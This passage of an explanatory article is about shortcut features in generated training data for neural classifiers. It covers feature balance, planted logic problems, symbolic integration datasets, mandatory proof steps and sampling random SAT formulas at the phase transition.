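# Avoiding shortcut features in synthetic training data for neural classifiers: balanced sampling and label-preserving augmentation

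## Classifiers, data generators and surface features

A binary classifier is a program that assigns one of two labels, usually written 1 (positive) and 0 (negative), to each input. Examples include a spam filter and a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. A neural classifier is a network with many adjustable weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights, adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's error on labelled examples. Training can take millions of examples. When no collection that large exists, engineers write a data generator (or sampler), a randomised program that outputs labelled examples.

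A generator can produce any number of training examples, and for tasks with exact answers it can label them without error. But the way it produces positives and negatives may give them different surface features, such as typical length, which a network can use to separate the classes without learning the task. Two families of methods address this problem. Balanced sampling draws both classes so that they share the same structure. Label-preserving augmentation expands a small set of correctly labelled examples by rewriting them in ways that don't change their labels.

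### Why a test set from the same generator misses the flaw

Researchers usually check a trained classifier on a test set, a batch of examples held back from training. This detects a network that has merely memorised its training data, but not a flaw that the training and test data share. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) note in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that researchers often produce both sets with the same procedure. Their simplest example of a flaw is a dataset in which every positive is shorter than every negative. A network that has learned only to measure length scores perfectly in training, and also on a million fresh examples, because the same program generated them.

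Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* in which they trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule, and testing on similar images could not show which of the three the network had learned. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the object.

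Training also favours simple features, according to earlier work summarised in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). The training objective is only to reduce error, so a network learns any feature that helps. It relies on simple features even when more informative ones are present but harder to learn.

### Class balance and feature balance

A surface feature is a property of an example that one can compute without solving the task: its length, its number of negations, how many different symbols it contains. Write φ(x) for the value of the feature on example x. A dataset has class balance when it holds equal numbers of positives and negatives. It has feature balance with respect to φ when

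P(label = 1 | φ(x) = v) = 1/2 for every value v that occurs.

Feature balance implies class balance, because if half the examples at every feature value are positive, then half of all examples are positive. The converse is false. For example, a dataset could contain 50 positives that are 10 to 19 symbols long and 50 negatives that are 20 to 29 symbols long. The classes are balanced, but the probability of a positive label is 1 at length 12 and 0 at length 25, and the rule "positive if shorter than 20" classifies all 100 examples correctly. If the dataset instead had ten possible lengths, with five positives and five negatives at each, length would carry no information about the label.

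The best accuracy that any rule can reach from φ alone is

Σᵥ P(φ(x) = v) · max{P(1 | v), 1 − P(1 | v)},

where P(1 | v) is short for the probability above. The sum equals 1 for the first dataset and 1/2 for the second, and it equals 1/2 only under feature balance. It therefore measures how badly a feature leaks.

Balancing features one at a time leaves a gap, which *Informativeness and Invariance* and other work on language data have pointed out: *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) observes that features can be uninformative singly and still reveal the label in combination. Another 100 examples show how:

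| | Few negations | Many negations |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 positives | 25 negatives |
| Long | 25 negatives | 25 positives |

Half of the short examples are positive, and so are half of the examples with few negations. Neither length nor negation count predicts the label alone, but together they determine it completely. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that a model able to exploit single words can also exploit some of these interactions. Balancing the pair (length, negations) as a single feature would fix the table, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each added feature.

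The definition follows an earlier one from language processing. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defines a "competency problem" as a task in which no single feature shifts the odds of the label, so that p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. The paper then considers a biased collector who discards each negative example containing a given feature with probability r and keeps everything else. For every positive with the feature, an average of 1 − r negatives remain, so the share of positives among examples with the feature becomes 1/(2 − r), or two thirds at r = 0.5. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples the same way does not reduce the bias. The same result applies to a generator that filters its own output.

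Researchers disagree about whether a correlation between one feature and the label is always a defect. Gardner and colleagues hold that it is for language understanding, because a competent reader does not judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone, even though the word suggests praise. *Informativeness and Invariance* objects that this treats all words alike, although replacing a review's adjective often reverses the verdict and replacing its subject rarely changes it. Similarly, adding a condition to a logical formula can only make it harder to satisfy, so the number of conditions is real evidence about whether it can be satisfied. Feature balance is best treated as a requirement for data meant to teach or test the full task, and the examples a deployed system encounters need not meet it.

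### From leaking feature to shortcut

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data and that a network uses instead of learning the task. A feature can predict the label without the network coming to depend on it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examines a large synthetic corpus of mathematics, science and code. A simple classifier using only five surface statistics distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a ranking score of 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. Yet a model trained on this corpus relied on the statistics no more than a model trained on a paraphrased version without them. The evidence is weak because both models answered under 30% of four-option questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%, and a model that has learned so little has had few opportunities to learn a shortcut.

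In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues popularised "shortcut learning" as a common name for failures that researchers had described as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. They describe the same pattern in animals and students. In one of their stories, rats surprised experimenters by seeming to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls despite their poor colour vision, but they were using the smell of the paint.

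In fake-news detection, for example, published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on a popular corpus. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the corpus combines 21,417 real articles from a single news agency with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name occurs in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma also trained a partial-input baseline, a classifier deliberately given only part of each example. Given the subject label and none of the text, it made no errors, because the two classes share no subject labels.

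Removing the subject labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered a simple text classifier's score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because house style still revealed the source. On an independently built corpus of political claims, Verma's classifiers, one of them a neural language model, ranked true and false items barely better than chance. Those claims are much shorter than news articles, so the change of genre may explain some of the drop, but it does not explain the perfect score from the subject label.

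### Satisfiability, entailment and query containment

Leaks are easiest to measure where every example has one provably correct label. Three such tasks recur in the research on generated data.

Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or ¬x. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", such as (x ∨ ¬y), which holds if x is true or y is false. A SAT formula in the standard form joins clauses by "and", so all of them must hold at once. For example, (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) is satisfiable because setting y to true satisfies both clauses, but x ∧ ¬x is unsatisfiable because x cannot be both true and false.

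Entailment, written A ⊨ B, means that B is true in every situation in which A is true. "It is raining and cold" entails "it is raining", but the reverse does not hold, because it can rain on a warm day. A entails B exactly when "A and not B" is unsatisfiable, so entailment can be checked by testing satisfiability.

A query p is contained in a query q, written p ⊆ q, if every result of p is also a result of q on every database. Suppose p returns all employees who work in Paris and speak French, and q returns all employees who work in Paris. Then p ⊆ q whatever the records contain, but q is not contained in p, because a database can include a Paris employee who doesn't speak French. Yehuda and colleagues study query containment for conjunctive queries, which join their conditions with "and", as p does.

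NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. For example, a satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. For example, an assignment that makes propositional formula A true and B false shows that A does not entail B. Finding a certificate can take far longer than checking it. A formula with 60 variables has about 10¹⁸ assignments. Good solvers avoid trying them all, but in the worst case, every known exact method for the hardest problems in NP, including SAT and conjunctive query containment, needs time that grows faster than any fixed power of the input size.

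Whether that much computation is unavoidable is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still lists P ≠ NP as a conjecture. The known limits of fast generators depend on a stronger claim, that NP and coNP differ, which is also unproved.

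### Three ways to obtain a labelled example

The direct way to produce labelled data is to draw random examples and label each with a solver, a program that finds the true label exactly. The labels are correct, and the examples don't have to be constructed to have a known answer. However, solvers are too slow to label millions of large examples, and random draws may fall almost entirely into one class. Dropping every example on which the solver exceeds its time limit also filters the data. If large unsatisfiable formulas time out more often than large satisfiable ones, size begins to predict the label, as in the calculation by Gardner and colleagues.

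Planting means choosing the answer or proof first and then building the problem around it. A generator can make a satisfiable formula by fixing an assignment, drawing random clauses and keeping those that the assignment satisfies. This is fast for formulas of any size. But the assignment affects which clauses appear, and unsatisfiable formulas need a different construction, which introduces surface features of its own. Yehuda and colleagues warn that building one part of an example from another in this way can introduce superficial features and bias the data towards unrealistic cases.

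The third way is to rewrite an example whose label is already known. A solver labels a small set of seed formulas, and fast rewrites turn each one into many. Shuffling a formula's clauses preserves its label in either class, but class-specific rewrites preserve the label of only one. Deleting a clause keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable but may make an unsatisfiable one satisfiable, while adding a clause keeps an unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable but may make a satisfiable one unsatisfiable. A generator that uses each rewrite only where it is valid never mislabels a formula, but its satisfiable formulas shrink and its unsatisfiable ones grow. Rewrites also stay close to their seeds, so a hundred variants of one formula are less varied than a hundred separately generated formulas. Yehuda and colleagues used this method for query containment, and their network scored far better on fresh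 data from the same procedure than on pairs made in other ways.

### Matching the classes and covering the task

A good generator must meet two separate requirements. First, its positives and negatives should share their structure, so that chosen surface features do not separate them. Pairs or groups built for this purpose are called matched examples. Second, the generator must cover the task, meaning that its output should represent the whole range of problems the classifier is supposed to handle. Yehuda and colleagues call a sampler "complete" if it can produce every possible example with nonzero probability. Completeness is a minimum requirement, since a kind of problem that appears once in a billion draws will hardly influence training.

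A generator can meet either demand without meeting the other. Drawing formulas of all lengths over a fixed set of variables and labelling them with a solver covers the task well, but the long formulas are mostly unsatisfiable, so a classifier can use length to predict the label. Yehuda and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with the problem of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. A generator that outputs only planar networks, which can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, might match its classes perfectly in size and number of links. But no planar network contains five mutually linked points, so the hard part of the problem never appears, and a classifier with a perfect score on this data may do poorly on networks in general.

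Steps not usually considered part of the generator, such as image compression, can also create mismatches between classes. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a corpus for detecting AI-generated images in which all the real images had been compressed with one JPEG setting and all the synthetic images with another, so the file header alone separates them. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Fake or JPEG?*, using a different dataset, that detectors learn from differences in compression and image size, and that removing these differences made the detectors more robust to compression.

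## Choosing the answer first and building the problem around it

Logic datasets rely heavily on planting. The task is usually to label a hypothesis, given some premises, as entailment (the premises prove it), contradiction (they refute it) or neutral (they do neither). A planting generator makes an entailment example in four steps.

1. It draws a random proof. One such proof goes from "Ada swims" and "if Ada swims, she is fit" to "Ada is fit", and then, with "if Ada is fit, she sleeps well", to "Ada sleeps well".
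2. It states the proof's starting points as the premises and its last line as the hypothesis, and leaves out the line in between.
3. It adds irrelevant premises, or distractors, such as "if Ben swims, he is tired".
4. It shuffles the premises and records the number of steps in the proof, here two, as the problem's depth.

The label needs no solver because the hidden proof certifies it, and the proof stays valid whatever premises the generator adds. Negating the hypothesis gives a contradiction example whose label is equally certain. Neutral examples take more work. If the generator deletes a premise that the proof uses, the remaining premises may still prove the hypothesis by another route, so the generator must confirm the label some other way. Some generators fix even more in advance. One sampler for SimpleLogic, a set of rule-reasoning problems, chooses the truth value of every statement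 before it writes any rules.

*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes FLD×2, a large planted corpus. Its proofs have one to eight steps and draw on about 50 inference rules. The generator adds up to 20 distractors, many of them near misses. For example, where the proof uses "F implies H", a distractor may read "F and G together imply H". The generator then fills the formulas with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. Morishita and colleagues trained language models of up to 70 billion parameters on the corpus and measured gains of up to 30 points on logical reasoning benchmarks and up to 10 on mathematics and coding. Training on planted data can therefore improve performance on other tasks.

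The difficulty of a planted problem is much less certain than its label. A five-step proof shows that five steps are enough, but a shorter route may exist, or the answer may be visible in the way the problem is written. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) give a simple case of a visible answer in *Global Lyapunov functions*. To make an exercise in finding the roots of a polynomial, a generator can choose the roots 3, 5 and 7 and multiply out

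2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7) = 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210.

A network trained on the left-hand form would learn to copy the roots from the brackets. The right-hand form hides them.

### Forward and backward generation in symbolic integration

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a neural network to do symbolic integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. The network writes its answer symbol by symbol, so it is not a classifier and has no class label to exploit. But the method used to generate the data can still leave patterns in it. The effect is easy to measure here because differentiating an answer usually shows whether it is right.

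Forward generation draws a random function, uses an existing algebra program to integrate it, and discards the function if the program fails. Backward generation, which is a form of planting, draws a random function F, computes its derivative F′, and stores F′ as the problem and F as the answer. This is fast because differentiation is mechanical. Lample and Charton's third method uses integration by parts. Given random functions F and G with derivatives f and g, the identity ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG gives the integral of Fg whenever the dataset already contains the integral of fG.

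Problems from the forward method average 19 symbols and their answers 50, while problems from the backward method average 70 symbols and their answers 21. Lample and Charton trained networks on different combinations of the data and tested each network on new problems from every generator. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of the network's 50 best candidate answers was correct.

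| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Each network solves nearly all of its own generator's problems, but the forward and backward networks fail on most of each other's. Lample and Charton explain this by length: a network trained on backward data learns that integrating makes a formula shorter, which is false for forward data. The by-parts column is consistent with this, since by-parts problems are about as short as forward ones and the forward network does well on them. However, no experiment matched the datasets on length alone, and they differ in other ways. For example, the integral of x³ sin(x) contains 15 operators, so a backward generator is very unlikely to draw it.

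Lample and Charton also reported that their network outperformed commercial algebra software. On 500 backward problems, its first answer was correct 98.4% of the time, against 84.0% for Mathematica with a limit of 30 seconds. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, objected that this test set was heavily biased. The derivative of a formula is usually much longer than the formula itself. For example, sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))) has the derivative

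cos(sin(sin(sin(x)))) · cos(sin(sin(x))) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(x).

Davis thinks the comparison shows only that the network is good at integrating long expressions whose integrals are much shorter, a narrow case that the makers of algebra software had little reason to care about.

Davis also raised a possible shortcut that nobody had tested. A differentiation program probably writes the factors of a derivative in a fixed order, so the network may have learned to rely on that order and might fail if someone rearranged the factors. The data also contained no sums of a typical forward function and a typical backward one, and no functions without an elementary integral. The network would still give an answer for the latter, and it would always be wrong.

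*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) later supported the broader criticism with tests of the released network that had trained on all three kinds of data. The network integrated 30cos(39x) correctly but not 17cos(83x), and it integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately but not their sum. For functions of the form k·x⁴², with k between 1 and 100, its first answer was wrong 45.5% of the time. Mixing the generators had fixed the low scores on their own test sets, but the network still did not reliably apply the rules of integration.

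The test sets were also too similar to the training data. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) notes that many test expressions are nearly the same as training expressions, and says that mixing generators may not cure the overfitting and may just teach the network several sets of patterns. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), up to 74% of the test expressions differ from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. The survey adds that newer generators, modelled on classical integration algorithms, have addressed the length pattern, but the field still has no agreed benchmark.

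Some recent work still uses backward generation. *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO* (2025) substitutes random polynomials into another polynomial, expands the result and trains a network to recover the parts. Alfarano and colleagues did the most to hide the answer. They wanted a network to find Lyapunov functions, formulas that prove a dynamical system stable, so their generator starts from a random Lyapunov function V and builds a system around it. The simplest choice, a system equal to −∇V (the negative of V's gradient), would reduce the task to integration. A more elaborate version would leave the factor 1/‖∇V‖ visible in the equations, and a network could use it to work back to V. They therefore chose random terms that cancel such traces when the generator simplifies the system.

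Alfarano and colleagues had removed the visible traces of the answer, but the backward generator still covered the task unevenly. Their network scored 99% on held-out backward problems and 73% on problems from other distributions. Adding just 300 easier problems that existing algorithms could solve raised the score on other distributions to 84%.

### Steps that every proof must contain

In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) developed a way to measure how much of a planted proof a problem requires. They define a step as one application of an inference rule to particular premises to reach a particular conclusion. A step is mandatory if every proof of the goal contains it, so the goal can't be derived when that step is forbidden. A program can find the mandatory steps from a single proof by forbidding each step of that proof in turn and checking whether the goal can still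 be derived.

A problem might have the premises a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f, and the goal f. The planted proof uses modus ponens (from x and x→y, infer y) five times, deriving b, c, d, e and f in turn. If the reasoner may also use hypothetical syllogism (from x→y and y→z, infer x→z), it can instead derive d→f, c→f, b→f and a→f in turn, and then combine a with a→f to get f. No step is mandatory, because both proofs have five steps and they share none. Even the last steps differ, since the first proof derives f from e and e→f, and the second from a and a→f.

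These are two of 42 minimal proofs. Each step merges two neighbouring items in the row of six premises, so a proof amounts to a way of placing brackets around six items in a row. The number of ways to bracket n + 1 items is the Catalan number

Cₙ = (1/(n + 1)) · (2n choose n),

which for n = 5 is 252/6 = 42. Every one of these proofs takes five steps and uses all six premises. The label "depth 5" thus runs together the length of the shortest proof (five), the number of steps common to all proofs (zero) and the number of proofs (42).

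The number of mandatory steps depends on which rules are allowed. Without hypothetical syllogism, all five steps in the chain are mandatory. Adding rules can only create new proofs, so a mandatory step may become avoidable, but an avoidable step stays avoidable. When Juran and colleagues added rules that fuse two steps into one, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, though the ranking of problems stayed much the same.

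### What existing datasets require

Juran and colleagues applied these measures to eight datasets. *ProofWriter* (2020) contains English facts and rules generated from synthetic logic programs, with questions about what follows from them. ZebraLogic contains grid puzzles in which clues determine who owns what, and Blocksworld problems require a plan for rearranging stacked blocks. For planning problems, the researchers counted the actions that every successful plan must include.

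| Problems | Stated depth | Smallest proof or plan | Mandatory steps | Share with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all depths | 2.0 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | – | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld | – | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

Nearly every step of ProofWriter's smallest proofs is mandatory, so its stated depth reflects the reasoning required. A depth-5 problem in FLD×2 requires only about two particular steps. Part of the difference arises because FLD×2 counts applying a general statement to an individual as a separate step. Without those steps, the stated depth is 4.35, still twice the mandatory count. Juran and colleagues had to leave out 35% of the depth-5 problems because their proofs use forms of reasoning that the rules in the analysis don't include. With FLD×2's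 own derived rules, including contraposition, the mandatory count falls to 1.37.

In ProverQA, another planted dataset, the stated chain of reasoning includes more premises than the answer needs in 8% of the problems labeled easy and 54% of those labeled hard.

The audit also found a complete shortcut in a dataset meant to test memory for changing situations. Each story describes objects being placed in seven boxes and then added, removed or moved, followed by a question about what a box contains. In the basic version, the last sentence that mentions each object always reveals where it is, so a program can answer every question without tracking anything. A harder version moves a box's contents without naming them, and relying on the last mention is then right 82% of the time after one operation and 54% after five or more.

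### Building problems without a bypass

A generator could plant proofs as usual and keep only the problems in which every step is necessary. This works for short proofs but discards most of the problems with long ones. At 30 steps, only 5% of ordinarily planted problems in propositional logic require every step. Deleting distractors cannot remove a bypass that lies inside the planted proof, as in the chain from a to f.

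Juran and colleagues instead keep a catalogue of proof patterns that always allow a bypass, meaning a second proof of the same conclusion that avoids one of the steps. One pattern is a modus ponens whose simpler premise comes from another modus ponens, because hypothetical syllogism can replace that pair whatever the formulas are. To find such patterns, their program lists every combination of up to three rule applications, fills each one with fresh symbols, and searches for a bypass. They prove that a bypass found this way carries over to any larger proof containing the pattern, provided distinct symbols stay distinct and no step occurs twice. The catalogue for propositional logic has only six entries.

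The generator then builds a proof backward from its goal and rejects a rule as soon as it would complete a catalogued pattern. When the problem is finished, the program checks every planned step in full. If it still finds a bypass, it adds the new pattern to the catalogue and tries again. One problem built this way has these premises:

- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
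- If Tara drinks tea, Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.

The goal is "Kenji is calm". The only minimal proof has five steps, all of them necessary. It derives that Tara does not drink tea, uses Jonas's studies to reach the inner condition, concludes that Nora is not happy and Bob is tired, takes the part about Nora, and uses it to rule her out of the first premise. The method succeeded on 99–100% of requests for proofs of 20 to 60 steps, and a separate program re-checks each result. For neutral examples, the generator supplies countermodels, which are concrete situations showing that the premises do not settle the hypothesis.

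Requiring every step narrows the range of problems. If the rules include hypothetical syllogism, the generator can never output a chain of modus ponens steps, however common such chains are in ordinary reasoning. Someone who wants to teach these chains must remove that rule.

The number of mandatory steps predicts some models' errors well on problems built this way. The language model gpt-oss-120b, at low reasoning effort, correctly answered 89% of entailments and contradictions that required one to three steps, but 10% of those that required 13 or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors at any depth, so the problems are solvable as written.

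### Labels that leak through proofs

ProofWriter's problems have multi-step proofs, but the hypothesis alone is usually enough to predict the label. In its test set, 96% of contradictions have a negated hypothesis, compared with 7% of entailments. A rule that labels negated hypotheses as contradictions and all others as entailments is therefore right on 96% of contradictions and 93% of entailments, for a balanced accuracy of .945, without using the premises. In a sample of 400 such problems, the rule fails on 22, so a high score on ProofWriter is poor evidence that a network can follow proofs.

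Negation also produced a false result in one of the paper's own experiments, which tested whether training on problems with more mandatory steps improves a network. The experiment used problems with planted proofs of five to nine steps, split into two training sets. Problems in the first set required at most three of the planted steps, and problems in the second required all or nearly all of them. The sets matched in labels, planted depth and typical length. In the first comparison, the network trained on the second set scored .11 higher on QMLTP, a collection of modal logic problems, and .03 higher on two other tests.

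The two sets differed in an unmatched surface feature, whether the hypothesis was negated. Proofs with many mandatory steps more often ended in a negated contradiction. The share of negated hypotheses was .34 higher among contradictions than among entailments in the deep set, but only .13 higher in the shallow one. On QMLTP, the deep-trained network gained .19 where negation predicted the correct label and lost .15 where it predicted the wrong one, as expected if the network used negation as a shortcut. Juran and colleagues then rebuilt both sets so that half the examples of each label and planted depth had a negated hypothesis. Over fourteen training runs, they found no clear difference in accuracy on any of eight tests. The largest difference was .05 on QMLTP, with an interval from about zero to .10, so a small benefit remains possible.

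Selecting examples for one property can thus unbalance another. The appendix to *Certify What You Plant* describes four more comparisons in which an unintended difference decided the outcome:

- **Shared neutral examples.** A deep and a shallow training set used the same neutral examples. Proof depth then helped to separate neutral examples from the others, and this was enough to reverse the result.
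- **Generator style.** One training set combined entailments and contradictions from ordinary planting with neutral examples from the new construction. A network could recognise the neutral examples by their style, and it scored .32 on FLD×2. With neutral examples in the same style as the rest, it scored .60.
- **Hypothesis alone.** A simple word-count classifier that saw only the hypothesis, a partial-input baseline, reached .48 where chance is .33. The cause lay in the inference rules, which could not refute a statement of the form "all A are B", so such a hypothesis was never a contradiction. Two extra rules lowered the score to .39.
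- **The scoring method.** Some tests contain no neutral problems, so a network can score higher simply by answering "neutral" less often. An automatic search for the best training data found a mixture that did this, and it then failed a separate test.

To deal with the last problem, Juran and colleagues report how often a network predicts "neutral" separately from its two-way accuracy. They measure two-way accuracy only on entailments and contradictions, by checking which of those two labels the network scores higher.

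Balancing a feature in the training data does not guarantee that a network will ignore it. A network trained on an ordinarily planted set with negation balanced still scored .930 on ProofWriter, compared with .935 without the balancing, and did about as badly on the problems where negation misleads. Its reliance on negation must therefore have come from something other than the uneven negation in that set.

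### Training on deep, shallow and mixed data

The main training experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter language model, and 3,000 examples per training set. Juran and colleagues first compared training on problems requiring one to three steps with training on problems requiring eight or more. The model trained only on deep problems answered "neutral", meaning that nothing follows, on 53% of the FLD×2 problems it saw, compared with 2% for the model trained only on shallow ones. None of the FLD×2 problems are neutral. When the deep-trained model chose between entailment and contradiction, it was right 68% of the time, slightly more often than the shallow-trained model at 64%. Deep-only training had lowered the FLD×2 score by making the model answer "neutral" too often. Results for deep-only training varied widely between runs on Qwen3-0.6B, but the same drop appeared in two smaller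 models, SmolLM2-360M and Gemma-3-270M. Including some short proofs in the training set prevented the drop in all three models.

Training on problems whose answers had several minimal proofs instead of one made little difference. Two-way accuracy changed by at most three points, and of the two clear changes, one was an increase and the other a decrease.

Juran and colleagues then mixed nine types of problem, defined by their logic and number of mandatory steps. In some, the model had to decide whether a formula holds in a fully or partly described situation. Planting a proof does not produce this kind of task. They compared the mixture with an equal number of ordinarily planted problems in the style of FLD×2, using the same logics, solver and sentence templates. They trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with seven runs each.

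| Two-way accuracy | 0.6B, mixture | 0.6B, planted | 8B, mixture | 8B, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD×2 | .65 | .59 | .75 | .72 |
| ModalBench | .62 | .58 | .74 | .69 |
| ProverQA | .62 | .55 | .78 | .77 |
| ProofWriter | .86 | .94 | .83 | .87 |

The mixture scored higher than ordinary planting on FLD×2 and on ModalBench, a test of modal reasoning, at every Qwen model size. Ordinary planting scored higher on ProofWriter, mostly because of the negation cue. On the 22 problems where negation is misleading, the mixture led by 0.17 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.10 at 8 billion, but trailed slightly at 1.7 billion. Its advantage only partly transferred to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from another family.

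Most of the lead came from the range of problems in the mixture. When Juran and colleagues kept the proportions of the mixture but replaced its proof problems with ordinarily planted ones, accuracy did not change significantly on any test over seven runs. Sorting problems by planted depth instead of mandatory steps also made no detectable difference when all nine types had equal weight. Once they tuned the proportions, however, sorting by planted depth lowered accuracy, particularly on ModalBench, because planted depth does not accurately measure what each group of problems requires.

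Certified proofs were more useful when the model had to write out its reasoning. Juran and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to produce proofs. They counted an answer as grounded if it was correct and the premises it cited were sufficient on their own. On new problems from their construction, 63% of answers were grounded after training on certified problems, compared with 30% after training on ordinarily planted ones. For problems requiring 11 to 15 steps, the figures were 67% and 12%. The check covers the choice of premises but not the steps in between. The overall gap was also smaller, at 27% against 21%, for a larger model when the same amount of training was spread over five logics.

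The mixture's fully described situations list every fact, so anything unlisted is false. Models also applied this assumption to FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems, and began to label neutral hypotheses as contradictions. Hiding some facts in the training examples corrected this by making certain formulas undecidable and therefore neutral.

Juran and colleagues also tested models on groups of three related problems: an entailment, the same problem with a mandatory premise removed, and the same problem with its hypothesis negated. With every mixture, the models often still answered "entailment" when the premise was missing, even when the wording changed. No model got all three problems right in much more than a third of the groups.

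## Drawing both classes from one distribution at even odds

Planting leaks the label largely because positives and negatives come from different constructions. Phase-transition sampling instead draws random examples from one distribution and labels them with a solver. Random examples can nearly all fall into one class, so the distribution has an adjustable parameter. The generator first makes trial draws to measure how the share of positives changes with the parameter, then draws every training example at the setting where that share is about one half.

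### Random 3-SAT and the threshold near 4.27

To make a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, a generator fills each clause with three different variables chosen at random and negates each with probability 1/2. Almost all formulas are satisfiable when the clause density, α = m/n, is low, and almost none are when it is high.

Each clause rules out the one eighth of the 2ⁿ assignments that make all three of its literals false. The average number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero once the density exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19. The change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable comes at a lower density, because a few formulas with very many satisfying assignments pull the average up. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts the change at about 4.267 clauses per variable.

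The change is also abrupt. According to *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), Friedgut proved that there is a threshold density for each number of variables such that, as formulas grow, the probability of satisfiability tends to one at any fixed distance below the threshold and to zero at any fixed distance above it. He did not prove that the threshold converges to a single value.

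For small formulas, the point of even odds lies slightly higher. Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, used an empirical formula by Crawford and Auton:

m = 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3).

This gives 217 clauses for 50 variables (a density of 4.34) and 2,556 clauses for 600 variables (a density of 4.26). Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, and on average 50.2% were satisfiable.

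Fixing both n and m gives every formula the same number of variables, clauses and literals, so none of these counts can predict the label. If densities vary within a dataset, the number of clauses becomes a clue to the label. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested twelve language models, the newest being GPT-5, on random formulas with 75 variables at densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at density 3.5 and close to zero at 5.0 and above, and neither figure measures reasoning. A program that only counted clauses would have been accurate at both the lowest and highest densities.

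Those models did not use the density cue, although it was available. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, found the same with satisfiable formulas at density 3 and unsatisfiable ones at density 6. Two Llama models were right on 92% and 100% of the satisfiable formulas but on only 27% and 0% of the unsatisfiable ones. Nobody had trained these models on a set in which density predicted the label. A classifier trained on such a set could lower its loss by using density.

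The method extends beyond formulas with three literals per clause. In *The SAT Phase Transition*, Gent and Walsh found a sharp change in every class of random satisfiability problem they examined, including some with clauses of mixed length.

### Query containment and the ratio 2/15

Yehuda and colleagues looked for a similar threshold in query containment. Their distribution G(X, m) produces a conjunctive query with m conjunctions. Each conjunction names one of two tables, chosen at random, and fills the table's three columns with variables drawn, with repetition, from a set X. The query's constraint level is

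α = m / |X|,

the number of conjunctions divided by the number of available variables. With fewer variables to choose from, a query repeats them more often, and each repetition is a condition. Every row of table R₁ satisfies R₁(x₁, x₂, x₃), but only rows whose first two entries are equal satisfy R₁(x₁, x₁, x₂).

To make a pair, the generator draws p from G(X₁, m₁) and q from G(X₂, m₂), with m₁ at least as large as m₂. Yehuda and colleagues found by experiment that p ⊆ q holds about half the time when α₂/α₁ is near 2/15. They call the distribution of pairs at this ratio μ(m₁, m₂). For example, p might have 10 conjunctions over 5 variables and q might have 8 over 30. Then

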